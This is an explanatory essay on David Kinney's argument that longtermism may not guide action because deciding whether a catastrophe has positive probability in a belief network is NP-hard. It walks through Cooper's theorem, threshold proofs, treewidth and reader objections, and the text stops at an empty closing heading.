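# David Kinney's argument that longtermist calculations are computationally intractable

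## Kinney's work and the ideas the argument uses

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. In 2022 the philosopher David Kinney argued that people may be unable to work out what this view requires of them. Kinney reasoned that people can't know which far-future catastrophes deserve costly prevention unless they know which ones could happen at all. He argued that there may be no efficient general method for finding that out, even for someone who already has a full theory of how events depend on one another.

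Kinney posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. The index page for the forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* (2022) lists the post as *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*, dated 31 August 2022. "Red teaming" means attacking a plan to find its weak points. The organisers, Lizka, finm and jtm (2022), had invited critical work in June in *Announcing a contest*, where they planned to give out $100,000 and set a deadline of 1 September. The index shows 41 points and 46 comments for Kinney's post. The best-liked entries received several hundred points, but few entries with a score as low as Kinney's drew as much discussion.

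In a CV, Kinney lists the post under "Other Writing", apart from the journal articles, none of which has longtermism in its title. The CV also lists a talk, "Computational Complexity and Consequentialism", which Kinney gave in November 2022 at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The talk's title is broader than the post's, since consequentialism is the family of moral views on which the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, near or far. The argument as it stands is therefore a long and fairly technical forum post plus the replies under it. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper published the theorem at its centre in 1990, and anyone can check the proof. The premises that connect the theorem to ethics, and a few further proofs, rest only on Kinney's own text.

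### A philosopher of causal models

Kinney earned a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics in 2019, then spent two years at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex-systems research centre in New Mexico. When the post appeared, Kinney was a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, attached to the cognitive science programme and the University Center for Human Values. Kinney then spent a year as a lecturer in psychology at Yale, which overlapped with a visiting position at Google Research that lasted until December 2024. Since July 2024, Kinney has been an assistant professor at Washington University in St. Louis.

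Kinney's publications make his computational objection to longtermism less surprising. Several concern belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, which are sets of propositions joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. Philosophers and statisticians often read the arrows as running from cause to effect. Kinney's 2018 article *Imprecise Bayesian Networks as Causal Models* examines that reading for networks whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers.

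Kinney has also worked on how much detail a causal explanation should include. A doctor can tell a patient that smoking caused an illness, or can specify the brand, the number of cigarettes a day and the years of smoking. For most decisions, the patient doesn't need the extra detail. Kinney defended the practical value of such coarse-grained explanations in a 2019 article. Kinney and David Watson then studied causal feature learning for agents who want to maximise utility. In causal feature learning, an algorithm finds coarse variables of this kind in fine-grained data.

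At Princeton, Kinney studied the psychological side of the question with the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. In 2022 they presented a conference paper whose title summarizes its finding, *Evaluations of Causal Claims Reflect a Trade-Off Between Informativeness and Compression*. Compressing a causal model means describing the same system with fewer variables, or with fewer values for each, which usually loses some information. Two journal articles followed in 2024, *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* and *Tell Me Your (Cognitive) Budget and I'll Tell You What You Value*. An article forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Mind*, *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning*, addresses related questions.

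This research both motivates the forum post's argument and suggests a reply to it. A person who studies how hard it is for a limited mind to use a causal model will naturally ask how hard it is to use a model of the whole future. But if people cope with limited minds by keeping their models small, a longtermist can reply that nobody was ever going to reason from a model of the whole future anyway. Some of Kinney's readers made this reply.

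Kinney is very sceptical of expert forecasts in the post, but he has also worked on improving such estimates. He won the 2022 Ernest Nagel Prize for an article on how to generate accurate group credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities).

### Longtermism and expected value

Longtermism has stronger and weaker versions. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, describes longtermists as holding that what we ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects of our actions on the very long-run future. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define the view more exactly in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, limiting it to the most important decisions that people face today and splitting it into two claims. The first, about value, is that in those decisions every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much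 more good there than in the near future. The second, about duty, is that people ought to choose such an option.

Because the definition covers only certain decisions, someone can accept it and still believe in absolute rules against doing terrible things for the sake of the future, or apply it only when choosing which charity to support.

Most arguments for longtermism go by way of expected value: the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can support a clinic or a safety project, and measures value in lives saved. The clinic has a 90 per cent chance of saving 20 people and a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody:

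0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 18 lives.

The safety project will almost certainly make no difference. It lowers the probability of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in ten million:

0.0000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 100 lives.

By this measure the project is more than five times as good as the clinic. If the disaster would also prevent a trillion future people from ever living, counting those lives adds another 100,000 lives to the project's expected value. A large enough future can outweigh almost any present good in this way, provided the probability is not too small.

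If the disaster is impossible, its probability is already zero, so the project cannot lower it and the donor's money achieves nothing. This is true however large the future is, since a trillion times zero is still zero. Kinney stresses that a donor who is willing to act on very small probabilities therefore needs to be able to tell a very small probability from zero.

Kinney's objection is about computation, unlike the one longtermists usually hear, which is about prediction. Tarsney describes the usual worry that far-future effects may be so hard to foresee that near-term considerations mainly settle the expected value of what people do, however vast the future is. He tests this worry with two simple models that compare longtermist projects with near-term ones. More data or better science would partly address it. Kinney's difficulty would remain even for a person who had all the data and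 had arranged them in a theory, because that person would still have to compute an answer from the theory. If the computation takes longer than anyone has, the principle is not *action-guiding*, meaning that people cannot apply it to find out what it requires.

### How a belief network stores a theory

Kinney uses "theory" to mean a belief network. On the standard definition, a belief network consists of propositions, each true or false, with arrows joining some of them. A proposition's *parents* are those with an arrow running directly to it, and the arrows never form a cycle. Each proposition has a table giving its probability for every combination of truth values of its parents. Each proposition is also independent of its non-descendants given its parents, which means that once we know which of its parents are true, learning about any other proposition that is not downstream of it does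 not change its probability.

Four propositions about an imaginary country are enough to show what this achieves:

- *Drought*, which has no parents and a probability of 0.2.
- *Blockade*, which has no parents and a probability of 0.1.
- *Crop failure*, whose parent is drought. Its probability is 0.5 if there is a drought and 0.05 if there is none.
- *Famine*, whose parents are crop failure and blockade.

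The table for famine needs four rows:

| Crop failure | Blockade | Probability of famine |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.4 |
| yes | no | 0.1 |
| no | yes | 0.02 |
| no | no | 0 |

In this example, drought makes famine more likely, but only by ruining the harvest. Under the independence condition, someone who already knows that the crops failed and the ports are open learns nothing more about the chance of famine from being told that it did not rain.

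Because of that condition, the small tables fix the probability of every complete description of the country. One multiplies a single entry from each table. The probability of a drought, no blockade, a crop failure and a famine is

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.009.

There are sixteen such descriptions, and the same method applies to all of them. Listing their probabilities directly would take fifteen numbers (the sixteenth follows, since they sum to one), whereas the network needs eight. The saving can be much larger with more propositions. Thirty propositions allow more than a billion complete descriptions, but if no proposition has more than three parents, the network needs at most 240 numbers.

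Kinney's post gives a weaker condition. It requires only that a proposition's probability equal the average of its probabilities under each combination of its parents' truth values, weighted by how probable each combination is:

P(V = x) = Σ P(V = x | parents = π) × P(parents = π), summed over every combination π.

This is the law of total probability, which every probability distribution obeys, whatever arrows one draws. It is not enough to determine the whole distribution. If drought is the sole parent of both "the crops fail" and "the rivers run low", the law gives the probability of each, but not the probability that both happen in a drought year. Under the independence condition, that is the product of their separate probabilities in a drought year. Kinney also omits the ban on cycles. These slips in the exposition do not affect Cooper's theorem, which is about networks in the standard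 sense.

Working out the probability of one proposition from a network is called *inference*. In the example, the direct method for famine is to calculate the probability of each of the eight complete descriptions in which famine occurs, by multiplication, and add the results. The total is 0.01992, or about 2 per cent.

One of Kinney's readers asked why this should be hard for someone who already has the full probability distribution and could seemingly just look the answer up. It is hard because the network does not list the probability of every combination of propositions. It contains smaller tables from which that list can be calculated, and the list doubles in length with every proposition added. With thirty propositions, the direct method requires adding up more than half a billion products. There are often shortcuts. In the example, one can first calculate that crops fail with probability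 0.14, then ignore drought and use only the table for famine. But when many arrows connect the propositions, there may be no stage at which one can safely ignore any of them, and the partial results themselves become huge tables.

### P, NP and NP-hard

Whether some cleverer method would always get round this is a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows as the inputs get larger. A *problem* here is a yes-or-no question that one can ask about any member of a class of inputs. For example, "Is this number even?" is a problem, and 14 is one input to it.

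The class *P* contains the problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. This is usually what computer scientists mean by an "efficient" method. Kinney illustrates the idea with reading. If a 400-page book takes ten hours, a similar 800-page book may take twenty or even thirty hours, but not a thousand.

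Kinney's example of a problem that seems different is the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether any group of one or more numbers from a finite set of whole numbers adds up to zero. For the set −9, −4, 3, 6 and 14, the answer is yes, because −9, 3 and 6 add up to zero. The obvious method is to try every group. Five numbers form only 31 groups, but each further number roughly doubles the count, and a hundred numbers form about 10³⁰. A machine that tested a billion groups every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. Faster methods exist, but when Kinney wrote, nobody had found one that runs in polynomial time on every input.

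Checking an answer is much easier than finding one. If a friend points to −9, 3 and 6, adding them up confirms that the answer for the whole set is yes. Even with a hundred numbers, the check would take at most 99 additions. Kinney calls the group of numbers the friend points to a "hint". The class *NP* contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a hint that a person can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "not polynomial".) The definition doesn't require hints for "no" answers. If no group in a set adds up to zero, there is no evident hint that would prove this quickly.

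Every problem in P is also in NP, since someone who can solve a problem quickly can ignore the hint. P equals NP if every problem in NP is also in P, but most specialists believe that this is not the case.

A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to show how to quickly translate any input to a known NP-hard problem into an input to the new problem that has the same answer. A fast method for the new problem could then be used to solve the known one quickly. Subset-sum is NP-hard, and by Cooper's theorem, so is deciding whether a proposition in a belief network has a probability above zero. No NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

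The word "hard" here describes the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no single method is fast on every input to an NP-hard problem, but the share of inputs that are difficult may be large or small. Subset-sum is NP-hard, yet some sets are easy. If all the numbers in a set are positive, no group of them can add up to zero, so the answer is no. If the set contains both 5 and −5, the answer is yes, whatever other numbers it contains.

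## The argument, premise by premise

Kinney presents the argument twice, first in ordinary language and then in terms of belief networks. The ordinary version has three premises:

- *Prevent Possible Harms*: for any event that might occur, even in the very far future, there is some loss of utility so large that, if the event would bring it about, we ought to take costly steps now to make the event less likely or to soften its effects.
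- *Don't Prevent Impossible Harms*: for an event that will not occur, no loss is large enough to justify such steps.
- *No Efficient Algorithm*: there might be no efficient method that takes a theory of how all possible events depend on one another, together with any very harmful event, and correctly answers whether the event could occur according to the theory.

If all three premises are true, there might be no efficient way to find out which harmful events we ought to take costly steps against. To conclude from this that longtermism may not guide action, Kinney assumes that a principle guides action in general only if people can efficiently work out what it recommends in any given case. That standard is demanding, and many people would be content with a principle that gives answers in the cases they actually face.

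Kinney regards Don't Prevent Impossible Harms as close to a truism. If Venus left its orbit tomorrow and hit the Earth, the loss would be enormous, but Venus won't do that, so nobody should spend anything on preventing it. As one reader noticed, the wording is slightly off. If "will not occur" refers to what actually happens, then nobody whose house never catches fire should have bought a smoke alarm. The formal version avoids this problem because it uses probability zero instead.

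### The formal version

For a proposition V, let Δu(V) be the change in total utility if V is true rather than false. A catastrophe is a proposition for which this number is very negative. Let P(V = 1) be the probability that V is true, according to a belief network that represents the beliefs of some person or group. The two moral premises then become:

- If P(V = 1) > 0, there is a number δ such that, if Δu(V) < δ, those people ought to take costly steps against V.
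- If P(V = 1) = 0, there is no such number.

"Could occur" now means "has a probability above zero". To apply the premises, people must decide, given a belief network and a proposition in it, whether the proposition's probability is above zero. We can call this the *positive-probability problem*; Cooper calls it PIBNETD.

### Cooper's theorem

Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that this problem is NP-hard. The proof translates satisfiability, a known NP-hard problem, into questions about belief networks.

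An input to satisfiability is a formula built from variables that can each be true or false. In the version used here, each *clause* joins three variables with "or", and any of them may have a "not" in front. The formula joins the clauses with "and". The question is whether any choice of truth values makes the whole formula true. Course notes from the University of Illinois show how to turn such a formula into a network:

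1. Give each variable a node with no parents and a probability of 0.5, like a fair coin.
2. Give each clause a node whose parents are its three variables. The table for this node has eight rows, with probability 1 in the seven rows that make the clause true and 0 in the remaining row.
3. Add a node that is certain to be true if the first two clauses are both true, and certain to be false otherwise. Add another that combines this node with the third clause in the same way, and continue until the chain includes every clause.

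The last node in the chain is true exactly when the whole formula is true. Take the formula

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not-x1 or not-x2 or x3).

Three fair coins can land in eight ways, each with probability 1/8:

| x1 | x2 | x3 | First clause | Second clause | Last node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | true |
| true | true | false | true | false | false |
| true | false | true | true | true | true |
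| true | false | false | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true | false |

The last node is true in six rows, so its probability is 6/8, or 0.75. Now take the formula that contains all eight clauses one can make from these three variables, each with or without a "not". Each clause rules out exactly one row, so together they rule out every row, and the last node has probability 0. If we drop any one clause, one row remains and the probability rises to 1/8.

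With n variables, the probability of the last node is the number of satisfying choices divided by 2ⁿ, which is above zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied. The translation is also quick, because a formula with n variables and m clauses needs only n + 2m − 1 nodes, and no table has more than eight rows. The chain keeps the tables small. A single node with 100 clauses as its parents would need a table with about 10³⁰ rows. A fast method for the positive-probability problem would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability, and so for every problem in NP.

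Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, credit Cooper with the first proof that inference is NP-hard, and build a similarly shaped network for variables with more than two values. They measure a network's size by the number of bits needed to describe it, whereas Kinney counts its variables. Kinney's measure is awkward because a proposition with many parents has an enormous probability table, and just reading that table could take time exponential in the number of variables, whether or not P equals NP. Cooper's theorem doesn't depend on such tables, because its proof uses only networks with small tables.

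A "yes" answer to the positive-probability problem is easy to check given one complete description of the world in which the proposition is true and every table entry used is above zero. A single scenario of this kind is therefore enough to prove that a catastrophe is possible according to a theory. It may be hard to find such a scenario or to show that none exists.

Finding the exact probability is harder still. In an exercise published by aimacode, a site with material for an AI textbook, students are asked to show that exact inference is at least as hard as counting the choices that satisfy a formula. In the example, multiplying the probability, 0.75, by the 8 possible choices gives the count of 6. Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, describe computing the probability as hard for #P, the class of problems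 that involve counting valid hints.

The clause tables in the proof contain only zeros and ones. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, traces the difficulty of inference to tables like these, which are deterministic or nearly so, because they can encode a formula. The positive-probability problem is hard only for theories that give some complete descriptions zero probability. If every entry in a network is strictly between 0 and 1, every complete description has a positive probability, so the answer is "yes", without any calculation, for every proposition that is true in at least one description.

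The theorem yields Kinney's conclusion only if P does not equal NP. On 28 November 2026, The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described the question as unsolved, while Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026) reported rumours of unpublished results. The rumours cannot settle the question unless someone publishes a proof. Kinney allows for this uncertainty by concluding only that longtermism "may" fail to guide action. The post cites expert opinion to support the belief that P differs from NP, although elsewhere it urges scepticism of expert opinion about catastrophes, an irony it acknowledges.

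### From propositions to catastrophes

Cooper's theorem covers propositions of every kind, but longtermists want to know about those that describe terrible outcomes. Kinney therefore defines a narrower problem, in which the input is a network and a proposition V such that Δu(V) < δ "for some" real number δ. As written, this restriction excludes nothing, since even a proposition describing a good outcome, with Δu(V) = 5, satisfies it when δ = 6. Kinney evidently has a fixed δ in mind, such as the value of Δu for the loss of a billion lives.

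The narrower problem might be easier than the general one when δ is fixed, since catastrophes might always occupy simple positions in a network. Kinney tries to rule this out with a further premise, Independence of Bad Outcomes, which states that for any network, any assignment of utilities and any δ, no machine can take the network and δ as input and list the propositions that are bad enough. Kinney asks us to imagine a spreadsheet of propositions labelled only with numbers, and all the probabilities connecting them. Nobody could tell from it which propositions would be terrible if true.

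Taken literally, the premise is false. For one network and one assignment of utilities, the list of bad propositions is finite, so there is a machine that ignores its input and prints exactly that list. The spreadsheet supports a different claim, that no single machine prints the correct list for every assignment of utilities. This is true because the machine never receives the utilities, so it must print the same list whether a given proposition has high or low utility.

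One reader objected that intelligent agents steer away from bad outcomes, so probabilities may contain some information about which outcomes are bad. Kinney answered that a utility function contains information that nobody can extract from the probabilities alone. The reader may well be right about the actual world, but a theorem about the worst case requires only one family of networks in which the probabilities lack this information.

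A simpler repair, which needs no premise about machines, is to make the utilities part of the input and fix δ in advance. We can then build Cooper's network from a formula and mark the last node as the catastrophe, with a Δu below δ. The catastrophe has a positive probability exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so the problem is NP-hard even for catastrophes alone. This shows that hard questions about catastrophes can be constructed, but not that any catastrophe people worry about raises one. That depends on what their theories look like.

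### Positive probability and the decision to act

Even if we learn that a catastrophe has a positive probability, we can't tell from Prevent Possible Harms whether to act. The premise is that, for each such event, some loss would be large enough to require costly steps. That loss may be far larger for a one-in-a-trillion event than for a one-in-ten event. And if we learn that no costly steps are required, we can't conclude that the event is impossible, because it might just be too improbable for a loss of its size to require them.

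This leaves a gap in Kinney's inference from the premises to the claim that people can determine whether to act only if they can solve the positive-probability problem for harms. The inference would work if the same value of δ applied to every event. But the premise would then require people to take burdensome steps against every possible disaster above a fixed size, however improbable or hard to prevent, and hardly anyone believes that.

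One reader thought that most longtermists would reject even the weaker premise, because they would first ask what the steps cost and how much difference they make. The reader added that people can't prevent or soften every possible event, so the premise may conflict with the principle that "ought" implies "can", which Kinney relies on elsewhere. Could the argument instead use Greaves and MacAskill's definition of strong longtermism, which compares the options people have?

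It can, with a small addition to Cooper's network. Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or pay for a project that would certainly prevent the catastrophe at the last node. Let n be the number of variables in the formula, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill 2ⁿ⁺¹ people. If the formula can be satisfied, the catastrophe has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ, so the project saves at least two lives in expectation and is the better option. If it cannot be satisfied, the project saves nobody. With three variables the catastrophe would kill 16 people. For the two-clause formula above, the project is then worth

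0.75 × 16 = 12 lives,

and for the formula with all eight clauses it is worth nothing. A person who could always quickly identify the option with the higher expected value could therefore quickly solve satisfiability. The number of deaths takes only n + 2 binary digits to write down, so the translation stays short.

Researchers usually represent such choices as *influence diagrams*, which are belief networks with extra nodes for decisions and value. In *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, Cooper showed how to solve them with algorithms for belief networks.

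So longtermists who reject Prevent Possible Harms still face the computational problem if they accept that people ought to maximise expected value. This version of the argument has its own weakness, because the number of deaths doubles with every variable and reaches about 2.5 × 10³⁰ with 100 variables. Longtermists who set a limit on how bad an outcome can be have a reply to this version, though not necessarily to others.

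### Possible events with probability zero

Kinney also considers the objection that an event can be possible without having a positive probability. Suppose time is continuous and a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment between three and four o'clock. Each exact moment, including half past three, has zero probability of being the arrival time, yet the bus will arrive at one of them. If an arrival at exactly half past three would be a disaster, it seems reasonable to pay something to block the road.

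Kinney grants that this is a deep problem but puts the burden of solving it on the longtermist. Anyone who wants to pay to prevent some events of probability zero needs a decision theory that identifies which ones and still ranks ordinary actions by expected value. This seems a fair reply, since expected value gives such events no weight. The example also matters less for belief networks than it seems to, because a finite network of true-or-false propositions has finitely many complete descriptions and so contains nothing like an exact moment. The proposition that the bus arrives within one particular second has a positive probability, 1/3,600.

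A reader made a similar point in the comments on the post. An election night can go infinitely many ways, down to the exact spot where a candidate is standing at ten o'clock, but these fall into two classes, one for each candidate's victory, and each class clearly deserves a positive probability. The reader argued that catastrophes, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100, are broad classes too.

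Kinney replied that a broad class can still have probability zero. If we toss a fair coin infinitely many times, there are infinitely many possible sequences with only finitely many heads, yet the probability of getting one of them is zero. He added that people understand how votes produce a winner, but nobody understands advanced AI that well. The coin example shows that he is right about broad classes, but its probability of zero comes from a precise theory of the tosses. The reader could answer that people who lack such a theory have no grounds for assigning zero either.

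### Chances, credences and evidence

Much of the disagreement depends on what a probability is. One reader distinguished three readings, and the argument looks different on each.

*Objective chances* are probabilities in the world itself, independent of what anyone believes. Many propositions may already have a chance of 0 or 1, perhaps including those about AI catastrophes. But people often have no idea what the chances are, so a principle that depends on objective chances would fail to guide action for a reason unrelated to computation.

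People's *credences*, or degrees of belief, seem easy to find out, since people can ask themselves how confident they are. But checking whether a credence is *coherent* with all the others, meaning that together they obey the laws of probability, takes too much computation. If they aren't coherent, standard decision theories may not work. The reader suggested that a decision theory for people with incoherent credences might solve this problem.

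*Evidential probabilities* measure how strongly a person's evidence supports a proposition. The reader thought these were the best candidates for guiding action and agreed that people can't compute them all. But philosophers already widely accept that nobody can update all their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

The formal premises refer to a network of somebody's beliefs, which suggests that the probabilities are credences. But the argument depends on whether the network implies a probability of zero, even if the person who holds the beliefs hasn't worked it out. Kinney confirmed something like this when a reader proposed weakening the first premise to "Prevent Computably Possible Harms" and mentioned externalism. Externalists hold that whether a belief is justified can depend on facts the believer cannot access, and internalists deny it. Kinney described his own thinking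 as more externalist, and much longtermist reasoning as internalist in flavour. An internalist can reasonably object that a probability of zero is no reason to stop spending if nobody can compute it.

Another exchange involved the same ambiguity. A reader suggested that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, ignores Don't Prevent Impossible Harms when it funds long shots, since some of its projects never had any chance of success. Another reader objected that funding long shots doesn't require backing projects with a probability of zero. They were talking about different kinds of probability. A grantmaker can have a positive credence that a project will succeed even if its objective chance of success is zero, just as a gambler can give even odds on a coin that has already landed unseen.

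### Assigning a positive probability anyway

Several readers suggested to Kinney a simple way to avoid this problem, which is not to give something probability zero if you are unsure whether its probability is zero. One asked whether it is a core tenet of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats rational belief as a matter of probabilities, that all possible events get positive credence.

Kinney replied that not every event can have a positive probability when there are as many possible events as real numbers, as in the bus example. He also thought that the assumption begs the question against Don't Prevent Impossible Harms. It is hard to see why, since that premise is about events with probability zero. If there were no such events, the premise would still be true but would apply to nothing.

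His better reply is about coherence. A reader had invoked the principle of indifference, which tells people to divide their credence equally among possibilities they can't tell apart. Kinney accepts this where we know nothing about the alternatives. Here, though, a person already holds a theory, and the theory already implies either a positive probability or zero. Suppose the person gives each answer a credence of 0.5, and that the probability would be 0.01 if it were positive. The blend is

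0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.005.

If the theory in fact implies zero, the person now believes something that contradicts it and may spend a fortune because of that belief.

One might answer that people are often uncertain about the results of calculations they haven't done. Someone who is asked whether a huge number is prime can sensibly bet on it, although mathematics has already fixed the answer. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory of such bets, with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the market price of a share in the statement. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit these prices, where exploiting them roughly means making unlimited profits while risking a limited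 amount.

Kinney admires this work but doubts that it helps. If no efficient method can detect a contradiction, no efficient trader can profit from it. So the standard lets a person choose either a positive credence or zero. A reader disagreed, arguing that someone whose credence is zero would accept any odds and would lose heavily if they later moved to a positive one.

A theorem in *Logical Induction* partly supports the reader. Under this theorem, if a theory never refutes a statement, the statement's price cannot fall to zero in the long run. If it did, a trader could buy one share when the price was at most 1/2, another when it was at most 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on. The trader would never spend more than a dollar in total, but would accumulate shares without limit in a statement that may still be true.

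The theorem doesn't settle Kinney's case. A long enough calculation always determines whether a finite network gives a proposition a positive probability, and if the answer is no, the price of "yes" should go to zero. Until the calculation finishes, a mistake about one network costs a limited amount, which the standard permits. Kinney is therefore right that a person is free to pick any credence in a single case, but a general policy for picking credences is constrained. If someone sold shares in "yes" for nothing whenever the calculation was unfinished, and the answer kept turning out to be yes, a trader could take every free share and profit without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that their algorithm learns to use suitable statistical summaries when the answers look random. If three in ten of a long series of similar networks give "yes", and no quick test separates them from the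 rest, the algorithm's credence should settle near 0.3. But it is hard to say which series an unprecedented catastrophe belongs to.

### Kinney on fanaticism

*Fanaticism* is the willingness to make any sacrifice to reduce an arbitrarily small probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. Kinney sides with Greaves and MacAskill in resisting critics, who often treat fanaticism as a reason to reject longtermism. He thinks that if we could use Prevent Possible Harms to guide our actions, and it recommended fanaticism, we ought to be fanatics.

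In the discussion, Kinney added that he accepts fanaticism in principle, provided that some events have probability zero. If every event has a positive probability, he fears that people will spend more and more on less and less probable catastrophes. One reader saw no problem, since work on a very improbable catastrophe would be less cost-effective than work on other causes. That holds if there is a limit to how bad things can get, but without one, a larger imagined loss can always make up for a smaller probability.

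Another reader suspected that this unease was Kinney's real objection and that computational complexity had little to do with it. The reader compared it to the unease people feel about Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Kinney answered that computation makes the problem worse. The positive probability might contradict the person's other beliefs, and checking whether it does may be intractable, a worry that the classic wager doesn't raise. This difference matters most to a fanatic, who may commit a whole budget because of one probability that should have been zero. But yet another reader observed that Kinney can make the argument without defending fanaticism, because deciding whether a probability exceeds some small threshold is also NP-hard.

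## Whether thresholds, simpler models or approximation avoid the problem

Longtermists don't need to know whether a catastrophe has any positive probability at all if there is a limit to how much people could lose and a minimum to what prevention costs. Let L be the largest possible loss and c the cost of the cheapest useful step, in the same units. Even a step that removed the danger completely would save at most L times the probability of the catastrophe in expectation, so it is worth its cost only if the probability exceeds c/L. Suppose a catastrophe would kill at most 10 billion people, and the cheapest step uses money that could save 100 lives elsewhere. The threshold is then

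100 / 10,000,000,000 = 0.00000001,

or one in 100 million. People can ignore anything less probable, whether or not it is strictly impossible. One of Kinney's readers proposed something similar, a "noise floor", as a cure for fanaticism.

### Why a threshold is still hard to check

Kinney anticipated this reply and argued that checking a threshold is also NP-hard. That is true, but Kinney's proof fails. It starts from Shimony's theorem that it is NP-hard to decide whether any complete description in a network has a probability above a given number. Kinney then supposes that we have a fast method for checking thresholds below one half. The method would show that either the catastrophe or its negation is more probable than the threshold, and Kinney infers that some complete description must be fairly probable. But the two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is always one half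 or more. We know this about every network without running the method, so the proof never uses the method's answer and can't show that the answer is hard to compute.

A sound proof takes only a small addition to Cooper's network, in which the last node, Y, is true exactly when a given formula is true. Fix a threshold t that is at least 0 and less than 1. Add a proposition B with no parents and probability t, and a proposition V that is true if B or Y is true. Since B is independent of Y,

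P(V) = t + (1 − t) × P(Y).

If no choice of truth values satisfies the formula, P(Y) is zero and P(V) equals the threshold t. If some choice does, P(Y) is at least 1/2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, and P(V) is above t. A fast method for checking thresholds would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too. With t = 0.01, P(V) is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.75 = 0.7525 for the two-clause formula used earlier and 0.01 for the formula with all eight clauses.

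Longtermists needn't be very troubled by this proof. A formula with 100 variables may have only one satisfying choice, and V then exceeds the threshold by less than 10⁻³⁰. A donor that close to the threshold loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly, because the cost and the expected benefit are nearly equal. Even with 10 billion lives at stake, the difference is less than 10⁻²⁰ of a life. Donors need a method that is right when the probability is clearly above or below the threshold, and the proof doesn't rule one out.

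### Networks that are easy

Cooper's theorem and the threshold proof both use networks that encode awkward formulas. Many networks are much easier. Suppose 50 propositions form a chain, each the only parent of the next. If we write down the probabilities of both "true" and "false", the tables have 198 entries: two for the first proposition and four for each of the others. The chain has 2⁵⁰ complete descriptions, more than a quadrillion, but nobody needs to list them. Say the first proposition has a probability of 0.2, and each later one has a probability of 0.5 if its parent is true and 0.1 if it is false. The second then has probability

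0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

We can now forget the first proposition and calculate the third from the second, which gives 0.172. After 49 such steps we reach the end of the chain.

With more arrows, we may have to keep track of several propositions at once. To measure how many, computer scientists group the propositions into overlapping clusters and join the clusters into a tree. Each proposition must appear in at least one cluster with all its parents, and the clusters containing any one proposition must form a connected part of the tree. The *treewidth* is one less than the size of the largest cluster, when the clusters are chosen to make that size as small as possible. In the chain, each cluster is a proposition and its parent, so the treewidth is 1.

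Inference needs a table for each cluster, and the table for a cluster of k propositions has 2ᵏ rows. A thousand clusters of ten propositions need about a million rows in total, which a computer can handle easily, but a single cluster of 100 needs about 10³⁰. Finding the best arrangement, the one whose largest cluster is as small as possible, is NP-hard. Becker and Geiger (2001) gave an algorithm that finds an arrangement whose largest cluster is at most 3.67 times the minimum size. If the best arrangement of n propositions has clusters no larger than log₂ n, each table then has at most n³·⁶⁷ rows, and inference takes polynomial time.

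Kinney accepts that a proposition in a sparse part of a network can be computationally easy to handle, but he doesn't expect propositions about catastrophes to be in sparse parts.

A reader made the stronger objection that forecasters must already be using tractable models, or they could not have produced any numbers. A theorem about intractable networks therefore cannot show whether their forecasts are any good. The important question is whether tractable models predict well, and the reader thought only about two paragraphs of the post addressed it.

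Kinney replied that people sometimes handle rich models, as a tennis player may when returning a serve, and again raised his worry about coherence. In the post, he also asks what justifies using a particular simple model. For climate change, several models, each supported by data, all assign a positive probability to a catastrophe. Kinney denies that there is anything comparable for AI.

A small example supports his worry. Suppose a dam will burst only if meltwater fills the reservoir while ice blocks the spillway. Meltwater comes in every warm spring and never in a cold one, ice comes in every cold spring and never in a warm one, and half of all springs are warm. The dam can't burst. Now someone simplifies the model by leaving out the temperature and treating meltwater and ice as independent. The probability of a burst becomes

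0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The simpler model is easier to use but badly wrong. The mistake is easy to see here, but in a theory with thousands of connections it may be very hard to tell which ones are safe to leave out.

I think Kinney is right that being able to calculate a number is no reason to believe it, but this point is mostly about evidence.

It applies to models of next year's harvest as much as to models of the far future. Complexity theory also implies that people can't always fix the problem by writing down everything they believe and working out the consequences.

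### Sampling and its cost

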